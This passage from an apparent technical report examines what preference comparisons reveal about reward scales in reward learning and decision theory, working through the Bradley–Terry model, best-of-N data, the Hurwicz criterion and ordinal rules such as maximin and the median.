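Three responses are usually too few to fix the ratios between the gaps in reward. The rewards 0, 1 and 8 have gaps of 1, 7 and 8, and the rewards 0, 1 and 3 have gaps of 1, 2 and 3. The second scale fits the right-hand column of the table perfectly if the link assigns 73.1, 99.91 and 99.97 per cent to gaps of 1, 2 and 3. Kallus's theorem rules this out by requiring a rich supply of comparisons. For every gap u in the range and every sufficiently small gap v, some prompt must have three responses with those gaps, and it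 must be possible for all three pairs to appear in the data. No finite list of prompts and responses satisfies this condition exactly, because it has only finitely many gaps. The theorem also assumes that the frequencies are known, and its argument fails if judges never err, because every gap then gives a frequency of 0 or 1.

The assumption of a common link is more doubtful, because judges probably find it easier to compare two short answers than two long proofs, even when the gap in quality is the same. Kallus also considers a weaker assumption, that the noise can vary from pair to pair but the better response wins more than half the time. Under this assumption, any reward function that orders each pair correctly fits the data. The data therefore fix only the order of the rewards, unless the rewards have a very restricted form, such as a weighted sum of known features.

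Some violations of the Bradley–Terry model are visible in the data. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses judges whose attention varies between comparisons, and shows that scores can represent their choices exactly only if the log-odds around every cycle sum to zero. With rewards 0, 1 and 2, the log-odds are 1 for highest over middle, 1 for middle over lowest and −2 for lowest over highest, which sum to zero. If judges are half as attentive when they compare the highest with the lowest, the −2 becomes −1 and the sum becomes 1. But a habit of preferring concise answers or familiar formats can leave the sum at zero, because the fitted scores absorb it. Such a habit can reverse the order of two responses when it outweighs the difference in reward that the judge notices.

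### Rewards learned from the best of several responses

The method of collecting the data can also produce a good fit to the Bradley–Terry model. In *best-of-N sampling*, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and a judge picks the best one. Each comparison in the data pairs the chosen response with a rejected one. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what rewards a Bradley–Terry model learns from such pairs when the judge always picks the response with the highest true reward.

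They first assume that the rejected response is a fresh draw from the same language model. The learned reward of a response is then the logarithm of

(its chance of being the best of N) / (its chance of appearing in a single draw),

plus a constant for the prompt. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this quantity ranks the responses in the same order as the true reward. The distances, however, depend on N and on how often the language model writes each response. The following values are for three possible responses, with the lowest set to zero.

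| How the data arise | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 2, all equally common | 0 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| N = 4, all equally common | 0 | 2.71 | 4.17 |
| N = 2, middle response 80% of draws, others 10% each | 0 | 2.30 | 2.94 |

In the first row, the chances of being the better of two draws are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9. We divide each by 1/3 and take logarithms to get the learned rewards. The calculation uses only the order of the true rewards, so it gives the same results whether they are 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 8.

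The judge makes no errors here, but the data still contain frequencies between 0 and 1. The middle response is sometimes the best of its batch, and the independent draw paired with it may be the highest response. When these two appear together in the first row's data, the highest is the chosen response five times out of eight. These frequencies come from the sampling and carry no information about how much better one response is than another.

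*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly whenever the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws for each prompt. An exact fit is therefore no evidence that the scores measure true distances. Learning the link function from the data would not solve this problem, because it would recover distances between scores that reflect how the responses were sampled.

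In practice, the rejected response usually comes from the same batch as the chosen one, either picked at random or as the worst of the batch. The chosen response is then always truly better, so widening the gaps between scores always improves the fit. Pukdee and colleagues note that the scores grow without limit unless the designer restricts the reward model. For a suitably bounded class of reward models, the learned gaps approach those of the independent case as N grows. The spacing therefore depends partly on the designer's bound.

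### Ease of choice and attitudes to risk

For decisions under risk, choices among lotteries show more directly how far apart an agent's rewards are. If the agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, these choices determine its utilities except for an arbitrary zero and unit, as the previous section explained. Choice noise can also give an interval scale, but that scale measures how easily the agent tells options apart, which may differ from the utility that should guide it when it takes risks.

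Someone offered either £50 or £51 will almost always take £51. If she does so 999 times in 1,000, the Bradley–Terry model estimates the gap between the two rewards at about 7. She may waver between two holidays, and the model then estimates a gap close to zero, even though this choice matters far more to her. The frequencies predict her next choice well, but they are a poor guide to how much risk she should accept for the better holiday.

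The choice between S and G shows that the two scales can differ. Suppose noisy comparisons of the grades Bad, Fair, Good and Excellent yield rewards of 0, 4, 5 and 9. One agent values a lottery at its mean reward, so it values S at 4 and G at 4.67. Another takes the mean of the square roots of the rewards and squares the result, so it values S at 4 and G at 3.05. Both agents assign the same value to each grade when it is certain. If both follow the Bradley–Terry model, they therefore compare the grades with identical frequencies, and no amount of data on the grades alone could distinguish them. Yet the first agent chooses S over G 34 per cent of the time, and the second 72 per cent.

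Published models of choice allow for agents like the second one. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) reviews models of noisy choice among lotteries and defines a *Fechnerian* model as one in which choice frequencies depend, through a common symmetric link, on differences in some utility function over lotteries. Expected utility is only a special case of such a function. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) separates the Fechnerian utility, which governs choice frequencies, from a second utility that takes priority over it. When an agent ranks all distinct options without error, the Fechnerian utility has no effect on its choices, but the agent can still have definite attitudes to risk.

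There is some evidence that the two scales are related. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a 1951 experiment by Mosteller and Nogee, who estimated utilities from bets that people accepted about half the time. In other decisions, the same people chose the option with the higher estimated utility more often when the utility gap was larger. This supports an increasing relation between utility gaps and choice frequencies, but it is a stronger claim that the same relation holds for all pairs. That assumption can affect conclusions about risk. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also report that when Buschena and Zilberman assumed equally large noise for all pairs, their data favoured alternatives to expected utility, but expected utility did as well as the alternatives when they let the size of the noise vary.

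The noise may also come from differences between people. If 73 per cent of judges prefer one response and 27 per cent prefer the other, each judge may still be consistent. The fitted gap then measures how widely the judges agree, not how strongly any of them feels. A designer who used the gap as a utility for choices under risk would have to assume that agreement rises with strength of preference.

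### Ambiguities of other kinds

Evidence can leave a reward function uncertain in ways largely unrelated to the spacing of an ordinal scale. When judges compare only responses to the same prompt, adding 100 to every reward for one prompt changes none of their choices. The added constant doesn't affect which response is best for a given prompt, but it can change which result is worst across prompts. It therefore matters to an agent that judges a policy, a way of responding to all prompts, by its worst result. Zeng and colleagues note that knowing the reward of one reference response removes the uncertainty about this constant.

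Errorless comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine even less about the rewards, since each prompt can have its own increasing scale. This is the case of independent scales from the first section, where the agent lacks even a single order of outcomes across prompts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two policies, one that gives the better response to the first prompt and another that gives the better response to the second. Two people can agree on which response is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would then give identical comparisons but prefer different policies, so no method that uses only those comparisons can find the policy that each person prefers.

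*Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers rewards from an agent's behaviour, has a different ambiguity. Suppose an agent makes a trip of two steps, with rewards of 0 and then 10, and counts the second reward at 90 per cent of its value, so the trip is worth 9. Rewards of 9 and then 0 give the same total but make the first step's reward the larger one. *Potential shaping* makes such changes systematically. It gives each position s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor, here 0.9. This changes the value of every course of action from a given position by the same amount, so it does not affect the agent's choices.

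In a standard model, an agent chooses better actions with higher probability. Skalse and colleagues, and later *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), show that even this agent reveals its rewards only up to potential shaping and one other change, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's mean reward the same. The unit of reward is again a convention. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus explain in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2026) that larger rewards and more random behaviour cancel out, so researchers fix the amount of randomness at 1.

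These ambiguities are harmless if the learned reward only has to produce an optimal policy in the environment where the data arose. In a new environment, the results of an action can have different probabilities, and rewards that used to have the same mean may have different means. Errorless comparisons are a problem even in the original environment. Skalse and colleagues single them out as insufficient for finding an optimal policy when actions have random results, because they supply only an order.

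## Does the Hurwicz rule depend on the scale?

The Hurwicz rule is the best-known rule that uses only the worst and best outcomes of each act. It takes a weighted average of the two rewards, so its result depends on the distances between rewards as well as their order. An agent that knows only the order and has no probabilities for the states can identify the two outcomes, but it doesn't know the distances.

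### The rule and its weight

Leonid Hurwicz, a Polish-American economist who later shared the Nobel prize for his work on mechanism design, proposed the rule in February 1951, in a three-page note for the Cowles Commission's series of discussion papers. According to the blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, he wanted a rule for situations where the evidence is too sparse to give the states probabilities. His rule gives an act with rewards x₁, …, xₙ the score

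H(x) = α · min(x₁, …, xₙ) + (1 − α) · max(x₁, …, xₙ),

where α is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent chooses the act with the highest score. A larger α makes the agent more cautious. At α = 1 only the worst reward counts and the rule becomes maximin. At α = 0 only the best reward counts and it becomes maximax.

Authors differ on whether α is the weight on the worst reward or the best. Luce and Raiffa (1957) and Ben Larbi and colleagues put it on the worst, as this report does. Maskin puts it on the best, as do Tran, Kreinovich and Nguyen in *Decision Making Under Interval Uncertainty*. A second post on the same blog, *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion*, describes α in words as the weight on the worst case but puts it on the best case in the formula. So α = 0.8 describes a pessimist in some texts and an optimist in others.

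Luce and Raiffa suggest a way for an agent to find its own α. One act yields 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, and another yields x in both. The agent adjusts x until it is indifferent between the two acts. Their scores, 1 − α and x, are then equal, so α = 1 − x. If the agent is indifferent at x = 3/8, its α is 5/8, and it can use this value in harder problems.

### Every weight between the ends allows both choices

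At α = 1/2, the gamble G scores (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5 on the first scale and the steady act S scores 4, so the agent takes G. When each reward is replaced by its square root, G scores (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 and S scores 2, so the agent takes S.

The same reversal is possible for every α strictly between 0 and 1. Changing the zero and the unit of the scale has no effect on the rule, because replacing u with au + b turns every score H into aH + b. We can therefore give Bad the number 0 and Excellent the number 1. Fair can then have any number t strictly between 0 and 1, since the order requires nothing more of it. S has a score of t. G has a score of α × 0 + (1 − α) × 1 = 1 − α, and its middle outcome plays no part. So G wins exactly when

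1 − α > t.

If α lies strictly between 0 and 1, so does 1 − α, and some admissible values of t lie below it while others lie above. Some scales therefore favour G and others favour S. The scale doesn't matter when α is 0 or 1. If α = 1, G scores 0 and loses whatever value the scale gives Fair, and if α = 0, G scores 1 and always wins.

The agent's choice can depend on the scale even when α is close to 0 or 1. With α = 0.9, G scores only 0.9 on the first scale, far below S's 4. But if we cube the rewards, G scores 0.1 × 729 = 72.9 and S scores 64, so the agent chooses G even though it is very cautious. With α = 0.1, G wins on the first scale by 8.1 to 4, but if we take the square root of the rewards three times, S wins by 1.189 to 1.184.

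A similar calculation covers any two acts. If one act has both the better worst outcome and the better best outcome, it has the higher score on every scale. The difficult case is a wide act whose worst outcome is worse than that of a narrow act and whose best outcome is better. The wide act has the higher score when

(1 − α) × [u(best of wide) − u(best of narrow)] > α × [u(worst of narrow) − u(worst of wide)].

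Both differences are positive on every admissible scale, and the order does not limit their ratio. For any α strictly between 0 and 1, we can therefore make either side of the comparison larger by increasing one difference and shrinking the other. So the agent's choice depends on the scale exactly when one act's range of outcomes extends beyond the other's at both ends.

Rostek (2010) writes in a footnote to *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* that the Hurwicz rule is "not ordinal", meaning that it depends on the scale. She was looking for rules that are less extreme than maximin and maximax but, like them, don't depend on the scale, and she names the Hurwicz rule as perhaps the closest existing idea.

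The agent can't always make up for a change of scale by changing α as well, though Luce and Raiffa's method seems to offer this. Suppose we square the rewards of the agent that was indifferent at x = 3/8. The steady reward becomes 9/64, so the agent's α is now 55/64, or 0.86 rather than 0.63. The two scales then agree about the choice that the agent used to find α, but they can disagree about other choices. Take a gamble that yields 1/4 or 1, and a steady act that yields 1/2. On the original scale the gamble scores 0.53 and the steady act 0.50, so the agent gambles. On the squared scale the gamble scores 0.19 and the steady act 0.25, so the agent plays safe. An indifference between S and G gives only one equation, 1 − α = t, where t is the position of Fair. The agent would need to know either α or t to solve for the other, and the order of the grades gives it neither.

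### Why only the worst and best outcomes matter

Whatever the scale, the formula ignores everything between the worst and the best outcome. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism*, this feature interested Hurwicz more than the formula did. Late in 1951 he characterised the class of rules that depend only on the two extremes, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later helped him simplify the result. In *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, Arrow and Hurwicz (1977) wanted their conditions to express fully the idea that no prior information singles out any state, and they also avoided assuming a fixed list of states.

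In Maskin's restatement, the theorem rests on four conditions:

- The agent's choices come from a single ranking of the acts.
- If an act is optimal, so is any available act that is at least as good in every state.
- The labels of the states do not matter.
- Splitting a state in two, with every act's outcome unchanged, does not affect the choice.

An agent meets these conditions if and only if it ranks acts by their worst and best outcomes alone, and ranks one act at least as high as another whenever its worst and best outcomes are each at least as good as the other's.

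We can illustrate the main idea of the proof with G, whose rewards are (0, 5, 9). Suppose there are two states and the agent compares the acts (0, 9) and (9, 0). They differ only in the labels of the states, so the agent is indifferent between them. Splitting the second state turns them into (0, 9, 9) and (9, 0, 0), and the agent must still be indifferent. Relabelling the states turns (9, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 9), which must be equally good. The agent is therefore indifferent between (0, 9, 9) and (0, 0, 9). G is at least as good as (0, 0, 9) in every state and no better than (0, 9, 9) in any, so it ranks equally with both. Its rank would be the same if the 5 were any other reward from 0 to 9.

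No step in this argument adds rewards or compares distances, so it works for grades as well as numbers. Ben Larbi and colleagues prove a similar theorem for an agent that has a ranking of outcomes but no list of states. They use two axioms. The first is that if the agent loses some of its options but keeps at least one optimal act, then all the remaining optimal acts, and no others, are now optimal. The second is that if two acts have one outcome in common, and every other outcome of the first act is better than every other outcome of the second, then the first act must rank at least as high.

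The theorem has surprising consequences. Luce and Raiffa describe a problem with 100 states in which one act yields 0 in the first state and 1 in the other 99, and a second act yields 1 in the first state and 0 in the rest. Both acts have a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1, so a Hurwicz agent is indifferent between them whatever its α. Critics find the first act obviously better. Luce and Raiffa reply on Hurwicz's behalf that this judgement treats the true state as more likely to be among the 99 than to be the first. A completely ignorant agent has no grounds for that, because the 99 states may be a single state described in unnecessary detail.

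The theorem determines the ranking of two acts only when one has both extremes at least as good as the other's. It leaves open the choice between S and G, because G has a worse worst outcome than S and a better best one. The agent may rank such pairs either way and need not trade the two extremes at a constant rate, so the theorem doesn't yield a weighted average. The weights could change with the size of the extremes, for example, or with the gap between them. Ben Larbi and colleagues also give a rule without weights, which compares the worst outcomes first and uses the best ones only to break a tie. This rule satisfies their axioms and can be applied directly to grades, whereas they note that the Hurwicz rule treats outcomes as real numbers.

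Instead of using a rule, an agent could keep a ranked list of pairs of worst and best grades. Five grades give only 15 such pairs, and the list would let it choose between S and G without any numbers. But an agent with this list knows more than the order of the grades, because the list records which improvements in the best outcome make up for which losses in the worst.

### How linearity brings in the weight

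According to *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion*, the mathematician John Milnor, not Hurwicz, first derived the weighted average from axioms, in *Games Against Nature* (1951). Milnor studied decision problems in which the unknown state takes the place of an opponent. His additional axiom, *linearity*, requires that the recommended act stay the same if we multiply every entry in the table by a positive constant or add a constant to every entry (TU Delft, *Lecture Slides Chapter 10*, 2010). He also assumes continuity, which rules out a preference that holds for every problem in a converging sequence but reverses at the limit.

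The derivation, which Maskin sets out, starts from the result that only the extremes matter. Take an act with worst reward 0 and best reward 1, and compare it with steady rewards. The agent prefers this act to low steady rewards and prefers high steady rewards to it, so there is some threshold c at which its preference switches. By continuity, it is indifferent at c itself. Now multiply every reward in this comparison by M − m and add m. The extremes 0 and 1 become m and M, and the steady reward c becomes

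m + c(M − m) = (1 − c)m + cM.

By linearity, the agent is still indifferent. An act with extremes m and M is therefore as good as the steady reward (1 − c)m + cM, and setting α = 1 − c gives the Hurwicz score. A single comparison between a gamble and a steady reward determines α, and by linearity, the same α applies to all other such comparisons.

Linearity requires the agent to make the same choice in two problems if a positive linear change of the rewards turns one into the other, so it requires an interval scale. Suppose the agent chooses between a steady 2 and an act that yields 0 or 4 in one problem, and between a steady 3 and an act that yields 2 or 4 in another. Halving the rewards in the first problem and adding 2 gives the second, so linearity requires the same choice in both. If we square all the rewards, the first problem offers a steady 4 against 0 or 16, and the second offers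 a steady 9 against 4 or 16. The only linear change that turns 0 into 4 and leaves 16 where it is turns 4 into 7, not 9. Linearity therefore doesn't connect these two problems on the squared scale, though it connects others that it didn't connect before. An agent that knows only the order of its rewards cannot tell which problems should receive the same answer.

Luce and Raiffa consider it "quite innocuous" to require that the choice not depend on the zero and unit of the utility scale. It is innocuous for an agent with an interval scale, but an agent that knows only the order of its rewards has reason to require much more. If it requires that the choice stay the same under every increasing change of scale, it must reject every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, because some increasing change moves a steady reward from below the threshold to above it.

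Maskin says that without the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the theorem about the worst and best outcomes still holds, because its four conditions depend only on the order of outcomes. The theorem about the weighted average no longer holds, because it requires all the agent's utility functions to be linear transformations of one another. He adds that linearity makes "no intuitive sense" in this setting.

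Tran and colleagues derive the same formula differently, for someone who knows only a lower bound m and an upper bound M on the profit from each option. They require that preferences stay the same when profits are counted in Vietnamese dong instead of dollars, and that the value of two independent ventures together equal the sum of their separate values. Suppose a range from 0 to 1 is worth a guaranteed profit of c. By the first requirement, a range from 0 to M − m is worth c(M − m). By the second, adding a guaranteed profit of m gives the range from m to M a value of c(M − m) + m, which is the Hurwicz formula with weight c on the best case.

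These requirements are reasonable for money. But converting dollars to dong multiplies every amount by the same number, and no currency conversion replaces amounts with their square roots. The second requirement applies only to outcomes we can add, and two products graded Fair don't add up to a grade. Tran and colleagues also find that, if a range need not be exactly as good as some certain profit, the agent may break ties between equal Hurwicz scores by always preferring the narrower range or always the wider one. With equal weights, for instance, a range from −1 to 1 ties with a certain 0, and a cautious person can choose the 0. This doesn't remove the dependence on the scale, because changing the scale changes which ranges tie.

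### The case for the rule when the scale is known

The Hurwicz rule has a good defence for an agent that has no probabilities for the states but can infer the distances between rewards from its preferences among lotteries. Taking square roots is not an admissible change of scale for this agent, so the ranking of S and G does not reverse.

Such an agent's utilities describe its attitude to known risks, and α describes its attitude to ignorance. If α = 5/8, an act that yields the best outcome in one state and the worst in the other is as good to the agent as a lottery with a known 3/8 chance of the best outcome and a 5/8 chance of the worst. Another agent could agree with it about every lottery and still value that act differently, so the two would have different values of α.

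The Hurwicz rule does not treat the 3/8 as a probability. The agent values the act at 3/8 whether the good outcome comes in the first state or the second. The probabilities of the two states would sum to 1, but these values sum to 3/4. With α = 1/2 they do sum to 1, but if there were three states, three acts that each pay off in a different state would be valued at 1/2 each, for a total of 3/2. Hurwicz scores do not depend on the number of states, so splitting a state, as in the traffic example, leaves them unchanged. This is the rule's advantage over treating all states as equally likely.

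The agent does, however, violate Milnor's requirement that adding a fixed bonus to every act in one state should not change the choice, which TU Delft's slides call *bonus invariance*. With α = 1/2 on the first scale, the agent chooses G, which scores 4.5, over S, which scores 4. If we add 10 to both acts in the second state, S becomes (4, 14, 4) and scores 9, while G becomes (0, 15, 9) and scores 7.5, so the agent switches to S. The bonus raises the best outcome of S by 10 but that of G by only 6, because G already had an outcome of 9 in the third state.

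Luce and Raiffa report an objection about coin tosses. Suppose one act yields (0, 1, 0) in three states and another yields (1, 0, 0). With α = 1/4, each scores 3/4. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them, its expected utilities in the three states are (1/2, 1/2, 0), and the Hurwicz score is only 3/8, even though either result of the toss selects an act that the agent considers equally good. Critics hold that randomising among optimal acts should itself be optimal, and Milnor used a condition of this kind to single out maximin. A defender can answer that the coin replaces a possible 1 with a sure 1/2 in two of the states, which an optimist about unknown states may dislike. But if the agent evaluates the selected act after the toss, the score is 3/4 again. It is hard to justify this difference between the scores before and after the toss, because the toss reveals nothing about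 the states.

### Should indifference be transitive?

The theorem about extremes has a more basic difficulty, which remains even if the agent knows the scale. G yields (0, 5, 9), which is never worse than (0, 0, 9) and is better in the second state, so it seems the agent should prefer G. But any rule that depends only on the extremes ranks the two acts equally.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that the conflict is general. No rule can always prefer an act that is at least as good in every state and better in some, while also meeting four other conditions: preferences are transitive, swapping two states makes no difference, splitting a state makes no difference, and adding an option does not change the ranking of the others. In the earlier proof, (0, 0, 9) is as good as (9, 0, 0), which is as good as (0, 9, 9). By transitivity,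 the agent must be indifferent between (0, 0, 9) and (0, 9, 9), although the second is better in the middle state and never worse. Gustafsson gives up the condition about splitting states. If he is right, dependence on how we divide the states is a problem for every plausible rule, not just for rules that treat the states as equally likely.

Luce and Raiffa consider a smaller repair, which is to delete every act if another available act does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. In their example, a Hurwicz agent ranks the acts (0, 4, 2, 2) and (4, 0, 0, 4) equal. If we add (4, 0, 0.1, 4), an agent using the repaired rule deletes the second act and keeps the first, although all three have the same minimum and maximum. The repaired rule's ranking of two acts can therefore depend on which other acts are available.

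*A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* proposes weighting the second-worst reward, the third-worst, and so on up to the best. If all these weights are positive, raising any reward raises the score, and G beats (0, 0, 9) as it should. But this rule depends on the scale whenever at least two positions have positive weight. An act that yields 0 in some states and 1 in the rest scores the total weight on the positions of the 1s, which is strictly between 0 and 1 for a suitable number of 1s. A steady act with reward t between 0 and 1 then beats this act on some scales and loses to it on others, as S did against G.

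Jaffray and Cohen (1980), in *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance*, instead question whether indifference has to be transitive. They require, among other things, that modifying the list of states should not change the choice, and find that any criterion meeting their requirements must involve intransitive indifference. Such an agent could be indifferent between (0, 0, 9) and (9, 0, 0), and between (9, 0, 0) and (0, 9, 9), yet prefer (0, 9, 9) to (0, 0, 9). In the first two comparisons, each act is better in some state, and the agent has no basis for weighing the states against each other. In the last, (0, 9, 9) is better in the middle state and worse in none, which is a reason to prefer it.

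Such an agent cannot give each act a single score and treat equal scores as indifference, because equality between numbers is transitive. In return, it gains some sensitivity to the outcomes between the extremes. Jaffray and Cohen show that, to a first approximation, their criteria depend only on each act's worst and best outcomes, with a smaller correction for effects linked to particular events. Arrow and Hurwicz exclude those effects by requiring indifference to be transitive. The correction can separate G from (0, 0, 9), which has the same extremes. S and G differ at both extremes, so the agent must still decide whether G's higher best outcome makes up for its lower worst outcome.

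## Which rules ignore the scale when no probabilities are known?

As the previous section showed, an agent that uses maximin takes the steady act S on every scale, and one that uses maximax takes the gamble G. An agent that ranks acts by their median reward also takes G both before and after we take square roots, because the medians are 4 for S and 5 for G on the first scale, and 2 and 2.24 after square roots. None of these rules uses probabilities. To see whether there are others, we first consider rules that give each act a summary value, then rules that compare acts without one.

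### Summary values built from minimum and maximum

Marichal (2002), in *On Order Invariant Synthesizing Functions*, describes every summary value that meets three conditions:

- *Preserved comparisons*: as in the first section, a common change of scale does not alter how the values of two acts compare.
- *Idempotence*: an act that yields r in every state has the value r.
- *Continuity*: the value does not jump when the rewards change gradually.

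Every such value has the form

F(x) = max over T of (min of xᵢ over the states i in T),

where T runs through a fixed list of groups of states. We find the lowest reward in each group and then take the highest of these. If the only group contains all the states, F is the lowest reward. If each state is a group by itself, F is the highest. With three states and the groups {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, F is the median. For G, with rewards (0, 5, 9), the lowest rewards in these groups are 0, 0 and 5, and the highest of them is 5. Marichal credits Yanovskaya with the first proof, in work on social choice, and Ovchinnikov with a closely related theorem about ordered sets in general.

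The first two conditions already imply that an act's value is one of its own rewards. If G had the value 4.5, halfway between its extremes, it would tie with an act that yields 4.5 in every state. But some strictly increasing functions leave 0, 5 and 9 unchanged and move 4.5 to 4.8. Applying one keeps G's rewards, and therefore its value, the same but raises the other act's value to 4.8, which breaks the tie. The same argument excludes every number except 0, 5 and 9.

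An act's value is one of its rewards, and which one can depend only on how the states are ordered by reward. For any other act whose rewards, like G's, rise from state 1 to state 3, some increasing function turns G's rewards into that act's rewards. So if G's value is its reward in state 2, that act's value is also its reward in state 2. With two states, there are two strict orders and two rewards to choose from in each, which gives four summary values: the reward in state 1, the reward in state 2, the lower reward and the higher reward.

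With more states, continuity is needed to exclude some candidates. One is the mode, the most frequent reward. Marichal and Mesiar break ties by taking the lowest. The act (0, 9, 9) has a mode of 9. If the second reward drops to 8.99, all three rewards are equally frequent, so the mode falls to 0.

Continuity normally depends on distances, which an ordinal scale lacks, but Marichal and Mesiar show that it has a counterpart for grades. If an act's grade in one state moves to a neighbouring grade, its summary grade stays the same or moves to a neighbouring one. We can also replace continuity with the requirement that raising a reward never lowers the act's value. The theorem then still holds if the scale has no top or bottom. If the scale has a known top, there are exceptions, such as the rule that gives an act the grade Excellent if any state yields Excellent, and its worst grade otherwise.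 This rule respects the order of the grades but treats the top grade differently from all the others.

There are 18 of these minimum–maximum values with three states and 166 with four, but most of them treat some states as more important than others. An agent with no reason to distinguish the states should give an act the same value when two states swap their rewards. Marichal shows that this leaves only the order statistics, which with three states are the lowest, middle and highest rewards. He also finds that, for an odd number of states, the median is the only order statistic that preserves ties when the scale is reversed, so it suits an agent that wants to treat good and bad outcomes alike.

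If each state can have its own scale, the minimum and maximum also fail, as the first section showed, and a rule can depend only on the reward in one fixed state. An agent that also treats the states as interchangeable cannot single out a state, so it must be indifferent between all acts.

A rule can rank acts without first computing a value for each. In *Comparison meaningful operators and ordinal invariant preferences*, Candeal and Induráin (2015) prove that a continuous ordinal-invariant ranking either ties all acts, comes from a summary value that changes along with the scale, or reverses a ranking that comes from such a value. If acts that are better in every state must also rank higher, only the second case is possible. Any other ordinal-invariant ranking that meets this condition must therefore be discontinuous.

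### Why complete ignorance removes the median

Suppose we split the first state into three, for example by dividing heavy traffic according to its cause. G's rewards become (0, 0, 0, 5, 9), and its median falls from 5 to 0. S still yields 4 in every state. An agent that ranks acts by their medians therefore switches from G to S, although only the description of the states has changed. The lowest and highest rewards of both acts stay the same.

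Every other order statistic between the extremes has the same problem. With two states, an order statistic is either the lowest reward or the highest. If a rule uses the lowest, the act (0, 1) ties with a steady 0. Splitting the first state into three and the second into two turns (0, 1) into (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). If splitting makes no difference, this act must also tie with a steady 0. The same is true of any act that yields 0 in some states and 1 in the others, however few of the states yield 0, so the rule must use the lowest reward for any number of states. If a rule uses the highest reward for two states, then by the same argument it must use the highest for any number. Maximin and maximax are therefore the only order statistics an agent can use under complete ignorance.

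If the agent knows only the set of outcomes that each act might have, with no list of states, splitting cannot affect the median of that set, because the set contains each outcome once. Ben Larbi and colleagues mention that Nitzan and Pattanaik gave axioms for a median rule in this setting, but the rule conflicts with Ben Larbi and colleagues' axiom about acts that share an outcome. Suppose one act might yield Bad or Excellent, and another might yield Bad, Weak or Fair. Both might yield Bad, and Excellent is better than Weak or Fair. But if the agent uses the lower of two middle outcomes as the median, the first act's median is Bad and the second's is Weak, so the rule prefers the second act. Using the upper one causes a similar conflict when the shared outcome is Excellent.

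### One verdict for all nested ranges

Maskin derives maximin, and lexicographic versions of maximin and maximax, from conditions on choices rather than on summary values. His central condition is ordinality, introduced in the first section, which requires the agent to choose corresponding acts in two problems whose outcomes have the same order.

A wide act yields 0 in one state and 9 in another, a low narrow act yields 2 and 3, and a high narrow act yields 5 and 6. The wide act has both the lowest and the highest outcome when compared with either narrow act. The order of outcomes is the same in both comparisons, so the agent must reach the same verdict in both. If it were indifferent in both, it would also have to be indifferent between the two narrow acts, but the high one is better in each state. The agent must therefore prefer the narrow act in every case of this kind or the wide act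 in every case. It cannot prefer the narrow act only when that act's outcomes are close to 9.

One more condition, *weak pessimism*, chooses between these two policies. It requires that the agent at least once choose an act when it could have had, and rejected, an act with a better best outcome. In other words, the agent does not always behave as if the best possible outcome will occur. Maskin proves that an agent uses maximin if and only if it meets weak pessimism, ordinality and five other conditions:

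- Its choices come from a single ranking of the acts.
- An act that is better in every state ranks higher.
- The labels of the states do not matter.
- Splitting a state does not matter.
- If a preference holds in every problem of a converging sequence, it does not reverse at the limit.

These conditions include the assumptions of Arrow and Hurwicz's theorem, so only the worst and best outcomes count. Weak pessimism guarantees one case in which the agent prefers an act N to an act W although W has the better best outcome. N must have the better worst outcome, because otherwise W would be at least as good at both extremes. All of N's outcomes therefore fall between W's worst and best outcomes.

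The preference for N over W extends to all other cases. A steady act that yields N's best outcome is at least as good as N, so the agent prefers it to W. By ordinality, the agent then prefers any steady act to any act whose range extends both above and below it. A narrow act that is not steady is at least as good as a steady act that yields the narrow act's worst outcome, so the agent also prefers the narrow act to any act whose range extends both above and below its own.

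The agent prefers act A to act B whenever A has the better worst outcome. If B has the better best outcome, A's range lies inside B's, so the agent prefers A. If A has the better best outcome, it is better at both extremes, so the agent again prefers A. If their best outcomes are equal, consider a third act whose extremes are both slightly better than B's but whose worst outcome is still below A's. The agent prefers this act to B, and it prefers A to this act because A's range lies inside the third act's. The condition on limits settles the remaining case, where the worst outcomes are equal. The agent prefers (0.1, 1) to (0, 9), (0.01, 1) to (0, 9), and so on, so it must consider (0, 1) at least as good as (0, 9). Since (0, 9) is never worse than (0, 1), the two acts tie.

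Maskin also adapts Milnor's argument for maximin, which averages the utilities of two acts. Averages are meaningless on an ordinal scale, so he uses betweenness instead, the condition that if two acts are optimal, so is any available act whose outcome in each state lies between theirs. The acts (0, 0, 9) and (0, 9, 0) tie, and (0, t, t) lies between them for every t from 0 to 9, so it must be at least as good as both. Letting t shrink to 0 makes (0, 0, 0) as good as (0, 0, 9), so the chance of getting 9 adds no value. This argument needs an outcome between any two that differ in value, so it does not apply to a scale of five grades. Maskin's theorem with weak pessimism has no such restriction.

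### Breaking ties between worst outcomes

Maximin ties G with (0, 0, 9), as does every rule that depends only on the best and worst outcomes. *Lexicographic maximin* breaks the tie by comparing the worst outcomes first, then the second-worst, and so on until two outcomes differ. G's ordered outcomes are 0, 5 and 9, so it wins on the second-worst outcome, 5 against 0. *Lexicographic maximax* starts with the best outcomes and works downwards. Between S and G, these rules agree with maximin and maximax respectively, because the two acts differ in both their worst and best outcomes.

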